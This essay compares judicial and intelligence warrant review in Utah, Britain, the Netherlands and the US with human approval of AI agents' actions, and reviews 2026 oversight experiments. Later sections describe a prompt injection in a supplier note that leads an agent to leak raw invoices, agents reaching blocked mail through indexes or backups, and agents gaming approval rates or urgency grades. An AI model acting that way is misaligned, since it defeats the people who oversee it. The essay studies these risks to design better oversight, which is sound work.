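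They then read 40 of the warrants that judges had approved within a minute, leaving out drunk-driving cases and resubmissions. These affidavits were about as long as the rest. One gave nearly 2,700 words of argument for a night-time "no-knock" search, in which police enter without announcing themselves. The judge approved it in 46 seconds, and reading it all in that time would require about 3,500 words a minute, faster than anyone reads. In another case, approved in 39 seconds, the officer had described a phone in the address field. The warrant named no owner and let police seize "[a] rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector."

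The phone warrant probably did no harm, but it plainly broke the rule of particularity. A simple program could have caught it by rejecting any request that named no person or place. The DNA warrant is harder to catch because every field was complete, but nothing connected the facts to the request.

According to reports that de Figueiredo and colleagues cite, the judge who approved the no-knock search of Breonna Taylor's home in Louisville, where police shot her dead in 2020, signed five such warrants in twelve minutes. With more time, the judge might have asked why the police needed to enter unannounced, since the affidavit offered little evidence that they did. But investigations also found that officers had lied under oath, and more time would not have solved that problem, because a judge cannot detect a plausible lie just by reading carefully.

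The study does not give an error rate for either sample, so it doesn't show what share of Utah's warrants judges should have rejected. It best supports the narrower claim that judges approved some long and serious applications without reading them.

De Figueiredo and colleagues reject a compulsory minimum review time as a remedy, because a judge can open a document and do something else until the timer runs out. They also doubt that a fixed points system could replace judgment. They prefer random audits, in which either a second judge reviews everything a colleague decides during a given hour or judges go over past decisions with police, prosecutors and defence lawyers. They would also tell judges how long their own reviews take and whether the searches they approved found anything, which judges seldom learn now. Their other suggestions cost more: additional judges, specialist reviewers,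 panels for the most dangerous warrants, and compulsory approval by a police chief or prosecutor before some requests reach the court.

Agents' requests would be easier to audit than police warrants. The host already keeps the request and the records behind it, so a second reviewer could see exactly what the first one saw. It would also be easier to give reviewers feedback, at least where the outcome is clear. For example, the person who let the hospital's agent disconnect a server could learn the next morning whether there had been an intruder.

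### Two streams in Britain

The British figures come from the *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) by the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO). IPCO supports the Judicial Commissioners, who give the second approval in the double lock. Since a merger in March 2024, it has also included the staff who approve requests for communications data (the who, when and where of a call or message, but not its content). The two groups handle such different numbers of requests that a combined approval rate would mean very little.

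In 2024, the Judicial Commissioners considered roughly 7,200 warrants and similar requests that they had the power to refuse. They refused 13, or about one in 550. Eight of these were for equipment interference (hacking into phones or computers), and three were requests to retain confidential lawyer-client material. The commissioners asked for clarification in another 93 cases, most of which were approved after the applicant supplied more information or revised the request.

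Under the urgent procedure, a warrant takes effect before a commissioner reviews it. Agencies used this procedure for 264 of 3,058 interception warrants (9%) and 565 of 3,028 equipment interference (hacking) warrants (19%). IPCO's tables do not separate refusals of urgent warrants from other refusals, so readers cannot tell whether the urgent cases were weaker.

Communications data requests are far more numerous. The monthly volumes in the office's case system total about 298,000 for 2024. A separate table, which counts slightly differently, lists 329,098 applications, up from 226,383 in 2020. Staff authorised 291,345 of them, returned 29,129 for rework and rejected 65, and applicants withdrew nearly all the others. Staff most often returned requests because the applicant had not shown that the data was necessary, and next most often because they doubted that the intrusion was proportionate.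 They also returned thousands over wrong dates and other inaccuracies.

IPCO treats the returns as evidence of careful scrutiny. The reasons for them partly support that, since deciding that a request is unnecessary takes more than checking a form. But the office is assessing its own work, and it publishes no review times for these requests. Utah's records include precise times but very little about why judges said no.

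### When a quarter of requests are urgent

The applicant grades each communications data request by urgency. Police and other authorities handle the most urgent grade, Priority 1, themselves. The office has set itself targets for the other three grades, the shortest of which is six working hours. These targets are not legal deadlines.

| Grade | Target for a decision | Share of requests, April 2024 | Share of requests, November 2024 |
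|---|---|---|---|
| Priority 2 | Six working hours | 25.1% | 17.7% |
| Priority 3 | End of the next working day | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| Priority 4 | End of the sixth working day | 47.4% | 50.3% |

The share of Priority 2 requests more than doubled between 2019 and April 2024, when it reached a quarter. This delayed routine applications, because staff had to handle the supposedly urgent ones first. Inspectors found that some authorities were misusing the grade, in some cases contrary to the official code of practice. After IPCO raised this with them and with the National Police Chiefs' Council, the share fell to 18% by November. Most of the requests that lost the grade seem to have moved down only one level, to the next working day.

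An investigator who marks a request as urgent gets an answer sooner, while other people's cases are delayed. Investigators don't need to be dishonest to do this, since most can think of a reason why their own case should not wait. As more requests are marked urgent, the routine queue slows down, which gives the remaining investigators a stronger reason to do the same.

Organisations that run agents would have the same incentive, and an agent could mark every request as urgent without anyone deciding that it should. The British remedy relied on inspectors who could examine individual cases and a police body that could put pressure on its members. A regulator might manage this with a few hundred hospitals, but hardly with a million small businesses. A simpler rule would give each organisation a fixed number of urgent requests a month, though a hospital might then have none left during a real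 attack.

These targets would all be too slow for the server, and the British system does not try to give outside approval in advance in its most urgent cases either. They would all be fast enough for the hospital's mailbox request, but dozens of such requests a day from each of several hundred hospitals would add up to millions a year, many times the number the British office decides.

### What the British office costs

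The government allocated the office £15.31 million for 2025/26, about 4% less than the year before. That is a little under £50 per request, based on the number of requests in 2024. This figure overstates the cost of a decision, because the same money pays for inspections (393 in 2024) and much else. But it leaves out the time police spend writing requests and getting internal approval.

IPCO has already cut costs by reducing the number of Judicial Commissioners from 15 to 13, each of whom now works 80 days a year instead of 90. It warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections, or longer target times for communications data requests. It expected demand for that data to grow by another 8 to 9% in 2025.

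IPCO could cope with the volume of requests by letting software decide the simpler ones, but it has ruled this out. In late 2024 it began to consider where AI tools might remove friction from its work, and it stated that people would stay involved and keep making the decisions. This is a commitment of principle, and IPCO offered no evidence that software would decide worse. The EU court took the same position in the French piracy case, although the British office handles more requests each year than the French scheme had at any stage that needed a human decision.

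Figures for 2025 would show whether use of the urgent grade stayed under control, but in early August 2026 the newest report listed on IPCO's *Annual Reports* page was still the one for 2024. That report appeared in December 2025, twenty months after urgent requests peaked. A supervisor of AI agents would need to find out much sooner that applicants were misusing the urgent grade to get faster decisions.

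### What a high approval rate proves

Critics of warrant systems often point to approval rates of 98% or 99% as proof that the reviewer is a rubber stamp. The inference is weaker than it looks. A refusal rate depends both on how many applications are bad and on how many of the bad ones the reviewer catches. If reviewers never refuse a good application, it is simply the product of the two:

refusal rate = share of applications that are bad × share of bad applications caught

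Suppose a judge refuses 2% of warrant applications. Perhaps 2% were bad and the judge caught every one. Or perhaps 20% were bad and the judge caught one in ten. The approval rate is 98% in both cases, but in the second the judge approved 18 bad applications in every hundred.

Few bad applications are likely to reach the judge. Senior officers and prosecutors stop some of them first. Investigators also learn what the judge will demand and do not submit applications that fall short, since a refusal wastes their time and a court may later exclude the evidence. A strict reviewer could therefore refuse very few applications because applicants know the reviewer is strict. The British office encourages this learning by telling police and other authorities why its staff return applications.

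But applicants can also learn habits that raise the approval rate without improving the searches. Several Utah officers told de Figueiredo and colleagues that they had waited to submit a request until a more favourable judge came on shift. Others may learn which phrases get approved.

The rate also depends on whether reviewers reject requests or send them back. British communications data staff rejected only 0.02% of the requests they decided but sent back 9%, close to the share of first submissions in Utah that failed or that officers withdrew. The rejection rate alone would make the British staff look like the most compliant reviewers of all. If their office had called its returns "refusals", the same work would look much stricter.

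Better evidence would have to separate the two numbers in the equation. The Utah study offers some evidence of this kind. Within the same district, some judges approved almost every application while others approved less than 80%. Judges take turns on call, so they should see broadly similar applications, although the allocation is not random and officers who wait for a lenient judge distort it. Good police screening cannot easily explain a gap that wide. Either the strict judges refused sound applications or the lenient ones approved bad ones, and the figures do not show which.

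The legal standard may explain part of the gap. In a 1982 survey cited by de Figueiredo and colleagues, 166 judges put the certainty needed for "probable cause" at anywhere from 10% to 90%, with an average of about 45%. Two judges could therefore read the same affidavit with equal care and still disagree. An authoriser for agents would need a more exact standard, or its decisions would depend on who was on duty.

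A 46-second approval can prove that a judge did not read a long affidavit, but even a twenty-minute review does not prove that the judge read it. Utah's judges took a median of almost seven minutes to deny a request, more than twice as long as to approve one. De Figueiredo and colleagues infer that judges expect to approve and slow down when something looks wrong. That is plausible, and it would mean that not all of the quick approvals were automatic. However, a judge who denies a request must also write a reason, which takes time.

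Researchers could also check how often searches succeed. If judges require something like even odds, police should find what they are looking for in roughly half of their searches or more. A much lower figure would suggest that judges were approving weak applications. Utah's officers report what they seized, which makes this check possible there, and de Figueiredo and colleagues plan to do it. Court challenges are a poorer guide because defendants rarely bring them. In an older study of 7,500 criminal cases that de Figueiredo and colleagues cite, defendants tried to get physical evidence excluded in fewer than 5% of cases and succeeded in fewer than 1%.

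British error reports have a similar weakness, because they don't count accurate requests that should not have been approved. Authorities and phone companies reported 1,730 errors in obtaining communications data in 2024, equal to 0.5% of authorisations. Most were mistakes like a mistyped phone number, which a reviewer is unlikely to spot.

A more direct method would be to give independent reviewers a random sample of past applications, both approved and refused, with the decisions removed and plenty of time to read them. The close reading in Utah was a partial version of this. The readers knew that a judge had approved every warrant they read, and they could not compare these with refused applications because the state had not kept the text of those. An approval system for agents should keep refused requests from the start.

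The most informative test would be to plant faulty requests among the real ones and count how many the reviewer catches. This would be awkward in courts, since an officer would have to swear to something false, but it is simple with agents because the host can generate a request that looks genuine and never carry it out. A reviewer who approves 99% of real requests is doing the job if they also catch nearly all the planted faults, but if they catch only one in twenty, their approvals are worth very little. The planted faults would have to include subtle ones, such as the missing link in the DNA case, or the test would show only that the reviewer notices blank fields.

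Such tests would matter more for agents than for police, because an outsider could learn even less from the approval rate. If a developer trained an agent to get its requests approved, the agent might learn to ask for less or to write more persuasive grounds for the same requests. Either would raise the approval rate. The hospital could find out which had happened by comparing the agent's abandoned drafts with the requests the agent submitted, if it kept those drafts. Police rarely leave a comparable record of searches they decided not to request.

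## Dutch and American disputes over the speed and volume of approval

Lawmakers can change the procedure when outside approval is too slow or there are too many requests. In 2024, a new Dutch law replaced some advance approvals of operations against foreign state hackers with supervision during the operation. That year, the US Congress considered requiring the FBI to get a warrant before searching intercepted messages for information about Americans, but chose approval inside the FBI instead.

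### The Dutch review board

The Netherlands has a civilian intelligence service, the AIVD, and a military one, the MIVD. Under a 2017 law, either service needs its minister's permission before it can hack a computer or tap a line. The request then goes to a review board, the TIB, made up of two members with long experience in the judiciary and a third with technical expertise. According to its annual report for 2025, the TIB checks that the operation is necessary and proportionate, that no milder method would do, and that the service has aimed it as narrowly as possible. The request must also contain everything the law prescribes. If the board finds the minister's permission unlawful, the operation cannot start. Permission usually lasts three months, and a renewal goes through the same steps. Another body, the CTIVD, checks what the services do during and after an operation.

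In 2025 the board judged 4,615 requests and dealt with about 96% of them within a week of the minister's permission. It had 17 staff at the end of the year and a budget of €2.15 million, or roughly €470 per request. That is several times what the British office spends on each request for communications data, but hacking operations are harder to assess.

The board rejected 206 requests, or 4.5%. The services revised and resubmitted most of them, and nearly 70% eventually passed. The board considered more than a quarter of its rejections of AIVD requests avoidable, because the request had left something out or described it carelessly. It partly blamed the AIVD's decision to do less legal checking of its own. A company whose agents apply for permission could easily make the same mistake. Cutting internal checks saves time at first, but the outside reviewer then has to find the errors and read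 the request twice.

In urgent cases the minister can give permission orally and the service can start at once. The written request must follow without delay, and if the board then finds the permission unlawful, the service must destroy what it collected. A case counts as urgent if the service has to act within seven days of learning that it needs to, which is about as long as the board normally takes to decide. The services used this procedure for 2.9% of requests in 2025, a smaller share than for British interception or hacking warrants.

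### Why a week was too long

The services' complaint was about investigating hackers who worked for states such as Russia and China. The Raad van State (2022), or Council of State, which advises on Dutch bills, summarised the government's case. The government said that the services often could not tell at the start whom they would have to investigate, and that the hackers kept moving between servers and other equipment. It said a service had to begin a new approval procedure each time it wanted to extend an operation to another device.

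A week is a reasonable time for one decision about a hacking operation. But if the hackers change servers every few days, a service that needs separate approval for each server will keep getting permission to enter machines the hackers have already left. The delay came from this requirement for separate approvals, known as particularity, as well as from the board's pace. More staff might have shortened each wait, but the service would still have needed just as many approvals.

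Some of the delay came from disagreement between the ministers and the board about what the 2017 law allowed, rather than from the time spent reading requests. Nobody could appeal the board's decisions, so its interpretation prevailed. The government argued that this had prevented some investigations from starting.

According to about:intel's *The Dutch Temporary Cyber Act*, the board's technical expert resigned in 2022 over fears that the proposed law would create a digital dragnet.

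### One approval for a moving target

The Temporary Act came into force on 1 July 2024 and expires four years later. Most of it covers only investigations into countries with an offensive cyber programme, while the 2017 law still governs other operations.

For hacking and tapping, the minister and the TIB still approve the operation before it begins. During the operation, the service may add other devices or accounts that the hackers use, without a new request. The CTIVD supervises these additions. If it finds one unlawful, it can order the service to stop, destroy the data, or both. The minister can appeal against either body's decisions to the judicial division of the Raad van State, the highest administrative court.

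For some other acts, such as scouting computer systems, the CTIVD's supervision completely replaces the TIB's advance review. The Act also added one advance check after rulings by the EU's highest court, so the services now need the TIB's approval to collect a person's traffic and location data in real time.

A hospital could use a similar arrangement when its agent responds to an intruder moving through the network. An authoriser would approve action against that intruder once, and the agent could then isolate every machine the intruder reached without making further requests.

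The risk is misjudging what belongs to the target. A device that state hackers use may belong to one of their victims, and about:intel notes that the Act makes it easier to enter the computers of Dutch people and companies that foreign states have hacked. The hospital's agent might likewise decide that an intruder controlled a doctor's laptop and cut it off. If the agent was wrong, no outsider could have stopped it, because the agent itself had extended the permission to cover the laptop.

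There is some evidence that looser permissions lead to wider intrusion. Before intercepting internet cables in bulk, the services take samples to find useful data streams. Under the 2017 law they had to justify each channel they sampled. The Temporary Act dropped the requirement to aim this sampling narrowly, although the TIB still approves it in advance. In 2025 the services sampled more streams, and more kinds of stream, according to the TIB. Parliament intended this wider sampling, so it was not an abuse. But it suggests that anyone who reduces the number of requests by broadening permissions should also measure how much more the applicants take.

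### A faster procedure that the services could barely use

The Raad van State thought the CTIVD's binding supervision sufficiently made up for the lost advance checks. It was less sure that the Act would speed up operations, because oversight would become more complicated and require much more work during and after each operation.

The CTIVD was not ready to do that work. In its letter to parliament, CTIVD (2025) said that in 2022 the government had promised it ten extra posts and the space for them, but that it could not move into suitable offices until April 2025. Hiring had resumed as soon as the government assigned it those offices. On 1 October 2025, fifteen months after the Act took effect, it began full supervision of the powers in use. The TIB had made its own review of requests conditional on the CTIVD being able to supervise them, so the services could not simply go ahead in the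 meantime.

The interior and defence ministers reported on the Act's first results in a letter of 19 December 2025, Rijkaart and Brekelmans (2025), *Invoeringstoets Tijdelijke wet*. It said that the services had been able to use some powers fully, including cable interception and scouting for hacking operations, but had barely used others. They had submitted only three pilot requests that involved adding devices or accounts, the change most directly aimed at the problem of moving targets. They had not run automated analysis on data from bulk interception, because they disagreed with both oversight bodies about how it could be applied.

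The ministers could not yet say firmly whether the Act had achieved its purpose, but they expected it to work well and said the power to add devices had made operations more effective. Three pilot requests are a small basis for those positive judgments, especially since the evidence came from interviews inside the two services that wanted the power.

The TIB (2025) was more sceptical. When a service asks to renew a permission, it must report what the operation has produced so far. From these reports, the board could not see that hacking under the Act had brought the significant extra results the services had hoped for. These reports are better evidence than interviews, but they cover few operations, and the board that assessed them had lost some of its powers to the Act. The board agreed with the ministers that it was too early for a full judgment. In 2025 it received only 70 requests under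 the Act, 1.5% of its total.

### How an appeal slowed down the decisions

In a few cases the TIB took more than four weeks to decide, which the ministers called disproportionately long. The board acknowledged the delays and attributed them largely to the new right of appeal. Previously it had only needed to tell a service what was wrong with a request. Now that a court might overturn its decision, it had to set out every element it had considered, including those that raised no problem, which made its written decisions much longer. Requests unaffected by the new rules took no longer than before.

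Parliament had introduced the appeal partly to break deadlocks between the ministers and the board. The ministers were pleased that disputes could now reach the highest court quickly, and they may be right that this helps. But the board had to prepare for an appeal whenever one seemed possible, and the ministers had brought only one appeal by the end of 2025.

In that case the board had rejected a permission after misunderstanding how far the permission went and how the service would reduce the data it collected. In May 2025 the court overturned the rejection and told the board to decide again. An outside authoriser would be at least as likely to misread an AI agent's technical request. If the hospital had no way to appeal, a mistaken refusal might never be noticed.

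On another occasion, the TIB saw that it would have to reject the renewal of an operation that had been running for years. An appeal under the new procedure might have interrupted the operation, so the board suggested that the service submit a second request under the 2017 law, which it approved immediately. The operation continued under the older procedure, which the services had considered too slow.

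### What supervision during an operation requires

The CTIVD had issued no binding orders under the Act by December 2025. It said milder interventions had been enough, partly because the services knew it could issue a binding order. This is plausible, although full supervision had begun only two months earlier. The CTIVD wants to keep this power and extend it, for example to sharing bulk data with foreign services, where it can currently only advise the minister.

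Discussion and persuasion are possible because an operation against foreign hackers may run for months. An agent could open a mailbox, copy its contents and finish the task before a supervisor had read the first alert, so supervision meant to happen during the task would in effect happen afterward. To prevent this, the host would have to divide long tasks into stages or hold back any step that a supervisor could not reverse. The Dutch experience does not show whether this would work, because nobody there was trying to stop anything within seconds.

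The ministers want to give the TIB a legal deadline. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026), a record of written questions and answers in the lower house of parliament, shows that neither law contains one. Under the 2017 law, the board only has to decide as soon as possible. Members of one party asked how the board could avoid badly reasoned decisions under time pressure. The ministers replied in April 2026 that the services were testing whether a deadline was workable and that the board saw drawbacks too.

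A deadline also needs a rule for what happens when it passes. If silence counts as consent, requests that an overloaded reviewer doesn't reach in time are approved, so an applicant can get more approved by sending more. This would be dangerous with agents because software can fill a queue so easily. If silence counts as refusal, applicants know when to stop waiting, but the deadline doesn't help anyone act in time.

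A bill to replace the 2017 law went out for public consultation in late August 2026, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2026). The bill, the *Wet bescherming nationale veiligheid door de inlichtingen- en veiligheidsdiensten*, would merge the TIB and the CTIVD. Both bodies had asked for a merger, arguing that a single overseer could follow an operation from the first request to the end. During the debate on 3 September, the opposition member Barbara Kathmann worried that the safeguards announced with the bill would restrict oversight in practice. Parliament expects to consider the bill in 2027.

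### Searching messages the FBI already holds

The American dispute is about searches of messages the government has already collected. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, added in 2008, allows US agencies to intercept the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies. A special court approves the programme's rules each year, but not the individual targets. If an American writes to a target, the government may collect that message too. FBI staff can then search their share of the data without a warrant for an American's name, phone number or email address.

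The government argues that it obtained the messages lawfully and needs no further permission to look through them. Critics reply that the search is when an official singles out a particular American, and that the FBI would have needed a court order to intercept that person's messages directly. In a ruling made public in January 2025, a federal judge in New York found that such searches generally require a warrant, but did not exclude the evidence in the case.

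The intelligence agencies publish the number of these searches every year.

| Year | FBI searches for Americans | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | 327 |
| 2023 | 57,094 | 156 |
| 2024 | 5,518 | 15 |
| 2025 | 7,413 | 20 |

The figure for 2021, counted the same way, was almost three million. In many of those searches, the FBI was looking for possible victims of foreign hackers attacking American infrastructure. The FBI had also set up its computers to include Section 702 data in searches by default. It changed this so that staff had to opt in, and it required a lawyer's approval for large batches of search terms. Much of the volume had evidently come from the way the software was set up rather than from investigators deciding they needed the data. Anyone designing approval for agents should look for such defaults before estimating how many reviewers to hire.

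In April 2024 Congress wrote internal approval into law. FBI staff must now get permission from a supervisor or an FBI lawyer before searching for an American, unless the search might help avert a threat to someone's life. They must also write down their reasons. Searches for politicians and some other sensitive subjects need approval from more senior officials, and the Justice Department audits searches afterwards. The law also banned most searches that look only for evidence of a crime.

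The number of searches fell by 90% between 2023 and 2024. Internal approval may have caused some of this, since people make fewer requests when they have to justify each one to a superior. But the ban took effect in the same year, and the FBI had been tightening its own rules since 2021. The totals also don't show whether staff stopped making careless searches or useful ones.

### The tied vote on a warrant

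Days before that law passed, an amendment to require a warrant for these searches failed in the House of Representatives on a 212 to 212 tie. The amendment made exceptions for emergencies, for people who consented, and for some searches for known malicious software.

Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, had argued that a warrant requirement would amount to a ban. Applying to a court and waiting for its decision would take too long when a threat was developing quickly, and would use up scarce staff. Many searches would also fail the legal test however fast the court worked. For example, the FBI may want to know at the start of an investigation whether a foreign hacker has contacted an American company. It has no probable cause to believe that the company has done anything wrong, since it may be the victim.

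Supporters of a warrant answered that the exceptions covered cases where minutes mattered. They also noted that the FBI's internal rules had not stopped its staff from searching for people arrested at protests and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

The Senate rejected a proposal that would have reduced the number of warrants by letting FBI staff search without one and requiring a warrant only to read the messages they found. Supporters said that under 2% of searches in 2022 had led anyone to read the contents of a message. At the 2023 volume, that rate would have meant at most about 1,100 warrants a year, or three a day.

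The supporters have the better case on volume. The Dutch board decides 4,615 requests a year with 17 staff, and the FBI made only about 900 more searches than that in 2024. A warrant application may take longer to assess than a typical Dutch request, but a country the size of the United States could still manage the work. Requiring a warrant for each search would have been unworkable at the 2021 volume.

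Wray's objections about speed and the legal test are harder to dismiss. An emergency exception helps only if staff recognise the emergency before they search, and they may be searching to find out whether there is one. Adding judges would not help with the victims either, because each judge would still have to apply the legal test. The hospital could run into the same difficulty. If its agent asked to search all staff mailboxes for a fraudulent message so that it could warn the recipients, an authoriser who required grounds for suspicion against each employee would have to refuse. To allow the search, the authoriser would need a different test, based on whether the search was narrow enough and whether the agent would ignore everything else it saw.

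The 2024 law extended Section 702 only until April 2026. Congress then extended it briefly, but it lapsed in June. A lapse does not end the interception immediately, because the special court's existing approvals remain valid until they expire. Talks on renewal were still under way in late 2026.

### The searches that nobody counted

An approval rule covers only the acts that somebody has classified as needing approval. For the FBI, the regulated act was a "query", meaning a search of the Section 702 data. But in one FBI system, staff who had opened a foreign target's communications could also filter them to show only those involving a chosen person, who might be an American.

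The FBI had not treated filtering as a new query, because the messages were already on the screen and the filter only hid some of them. Staff could therefore filter without the approval and written reasons that a query required, and the published totals did not include these searches. Justice Department lawyers considered choosing an American in the filter a query like any other. The department's inspector general described the problem in 2025.

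The FBI's reading has some merit, because people sort and filter documents all the time and requiring a supervisor's permission for every click would make the system unusable. But for the American concerned, the result is the same as if someone had searched the target's messages for that American's name. The staff who used the filter may not have meant to avoid the rules, since a button labelled as a filter gives them little reason to think of the rules.

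The filter also makes the low count for 2024 harder to interpret, because some of the apparent fall could be due to staff using the filter instead of making a query. The published figures never included uses of the filter, so nobody can work out from them how much of the fall is due to it.

Agents make this problem worse because they have many ways to get the same result. If the hospital requires approval for the function that opens an employee's mailbox, the agent might instead search an index of all the hospital's mail, restore a backup, or ask another program for a summary of the employee's messages. Even without looking for a loophole, an agent trained to finish its tasks would tend to use the index if the mailbox function returned "approval required" and the index returned the answer.

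A better rule would define the act by its effect, so that any step that retrieved an identified employee's messages needed approval, whatever function the agent used. This is harder to enforce than a list of functions, because the host has to inspect what the agent receives as well as what it requests. The hospital could instead give the agent no access to the index or the backups until an authoriser approved the search. It would also need to log the uses it considered exempt, so that if it later decided one of them should have needed approval, it could find out how often the agent had done it.

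## Experiments with people who approve an agent's actions

The records of judges and commissioners cannot show what share of bad requests they caught, because nobody knows how many requests were bad. In an experiment, researchers write the bad requests themselves, so they know how many there are. Several teams did this in 2026 with people supervising AI agents. Most participants acted as the agent's user and had no independence from the task, so the results apply more to permission prompts than to warrants.

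### One dangerous command per session

The largest study appeared in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an August announcement about the company's coding agent. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with the agent in an environment built for the study. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

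The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time (143 times). Anthropic's automatic approver blocked 89% of the same commands (937). The table shows how the decisions overlapped. Anthropic published the totals and the two cells where the tester and the software disagreed, and the other cells can be found by subtraction.

| | Approver blocked | Approver allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
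| Person allowed | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A hospital that already used the approver would gain very little by adding a person like these testers, since the two together would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. People refused 15% of the commands that the approver blocked, but only six (5%) of the 116 it allowed. If people's mistakes had been unrelated to the approver's, they would have refused about 16 of those 116. The commands the approver missed were probably harder for people to recognise too, although six refusals is little evidence. Any two-stage procedure has this weakness, because a second reviewer helps only by noticing things that the first one missed.

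Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time when they met it early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts, while the approver's rate stayed flat. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached a fiftieth prompt may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue also cannot explain most of the failures, because about five in six testers let the command through even early in a session.

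The 13.6% figure is a poor estimate of what a warrant system would catch. Anthropic sells the agent and reported the figure while explaining why it would replace most prompts with its own approver. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a destructive command threatened nothing they cared about, and some may have guessed that the study would not let them break anything. Unlike an outside officer reviewing a warrant, they had a task to finish and were given no written grounds to assess. Anthropic also did not report how many harmless commands the testers or the approver refused in these sessions, which matters because a reviewer can catch every dangerous command by refusing everything. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

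### An assistant that does more than it should

People caught far more in an experiment with milder misbehaviour. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of the agent's 18 proposed actions were necessary for its tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying travel insurance or reading the user's private messages. Every prompt described the action in plain language, with the amount, recipient or data involved.

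The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones and allowed 94% of the necessary ones, spending about eight seconds on each decision. Several things could explain why they did much better than Anthropic's testers. They could understand the prompts without technical knowledge, 18 decisions are too few to tire anyone, and more than a third of the actions deserved refusal, so refusing was routine.

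Some of their approvals may not have been mistakes. The agent had no instruction to buy $12 insurance, but a traveller might be glad to have it. People also distinguished between the excessive actions: 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% approved a public post that the user was travelling. An external authoriser would have less room for such preferences, because it would have to decide whether the stated grounds justified the act.

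Another 44 people saw only ten prompts, including all seven for excessive actions, because a model had already let eight necessary actions through. This group blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions, so removing nearly half the prompts did not make people more careful. The session lasted only minutes, though, and fewer prompts might help more over a working day.

The remaining 35 people wrote standing rules before the day began. For each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data), they chose whether the agent could always act, had to ask, or could never act. They blocked only 40% of the excessive actions, which after adjustment was about 20 percentage points lower than for people who approved each action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they approved two thirds of the excessive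 actions. Yan recruited some of this group separately after the original random assignment, so the comparison is less reliable.

The result is still a reason for caution about scoped permissions. An authoriser who tells the hospital's agent to ask again before deleting anything only postpones the decision, perhaps to a busier moment. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so an authoriser's impression would be poor evidence of how well the arrangement works.

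### What the reviewer sees

Some bad requests look normal on a permission prompt. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file has an ordinary name, so a reviewer can see the problem only by knowing what the user originally said and where the file's contents came from.

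Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each screen. Each participant approved or denied 12 requests, six legitimate and six unsafe. The simplest screen gave a short description of the action, and the next added its exact details, such as the file and recipient. A third screen also showed the user's original instructions and a complete chronological log of the agent's steps.

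The fourth screen contained the same facts as the third, arranged around the consequence of the action. It quoted the user's restriction, listed the exact transfer and stated the combined effect, for example that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer had to decide whether this broke the rules, and could check the statement by opening the log entries behind it.

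| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, arranged by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the first screen and the third, and by another 8.3 when the facts were rearranged. The second drop is uncertain, because the estimated difference after adjustment was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The consequence screen was about five seconds faster than the log, which is some reason to prefer it even if it prevents no more mistakes.

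These results support the old rule that an applicant must supply facts as well as a conclusion. But the informative screens took at least twice as long to read as the short description, and participants with the best screen still approved a quarter of the unsafe requests. When the violation depended on several earlier steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the consequence screen and 7 of 30 with the plain log.

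A real reviewer would probably do worse. Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, so participants had good reason to expect trouble. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this and call for studies in which violations are rarer.

The statements on the fourth screen were also always correct, whereas in a working system they would come from monitoring software. In a separate test, the team's monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and marked the other six as having too little evidence to decide. A reviewer who relied on its summaries could miss the same seven. Hossain and colleagues want to test whether people notice when summaries are deliberately wrong.

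*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check the record of an agent's work. People missed errors when they read the usual list of steps. A better display helped them find errors faster, but it also made them more confident when they were wrong.

Many current prompts show less than even the simpler screens in these experiments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 user reports about agents and files, attributes 31 of them partly to prompts that displayed a command without its effects. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains, and even a careful reader can't tell from the prompt what that code does.

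Reviewers can also approve a plan before the agent starts, much as the Dutch board approves an operation. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising agents on live websites, with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the strategies built around a plan, but those strategies did not help people as much in stopping such an action once it appeared. Approving the plan therefore seems useful for preventing problematic actions, but dangerous steps within it still need their own check.

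### Why attention lapses

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) reviewed research on human oversight and argued that supervising an automated system weakens the abilities needed to supervise it. Several mechanisms contribute, and they call for different remedies.

Approval fatigue comes from the number of decisions, so breaks, shifts and fewer requests should help. Even a well-rested supervisor can become complacent when a system is nearly always right, because checking comes to seem like a waste of effort. Automation bias can lead someone to accept a machine's wrong suggestion even on their first request of the day.

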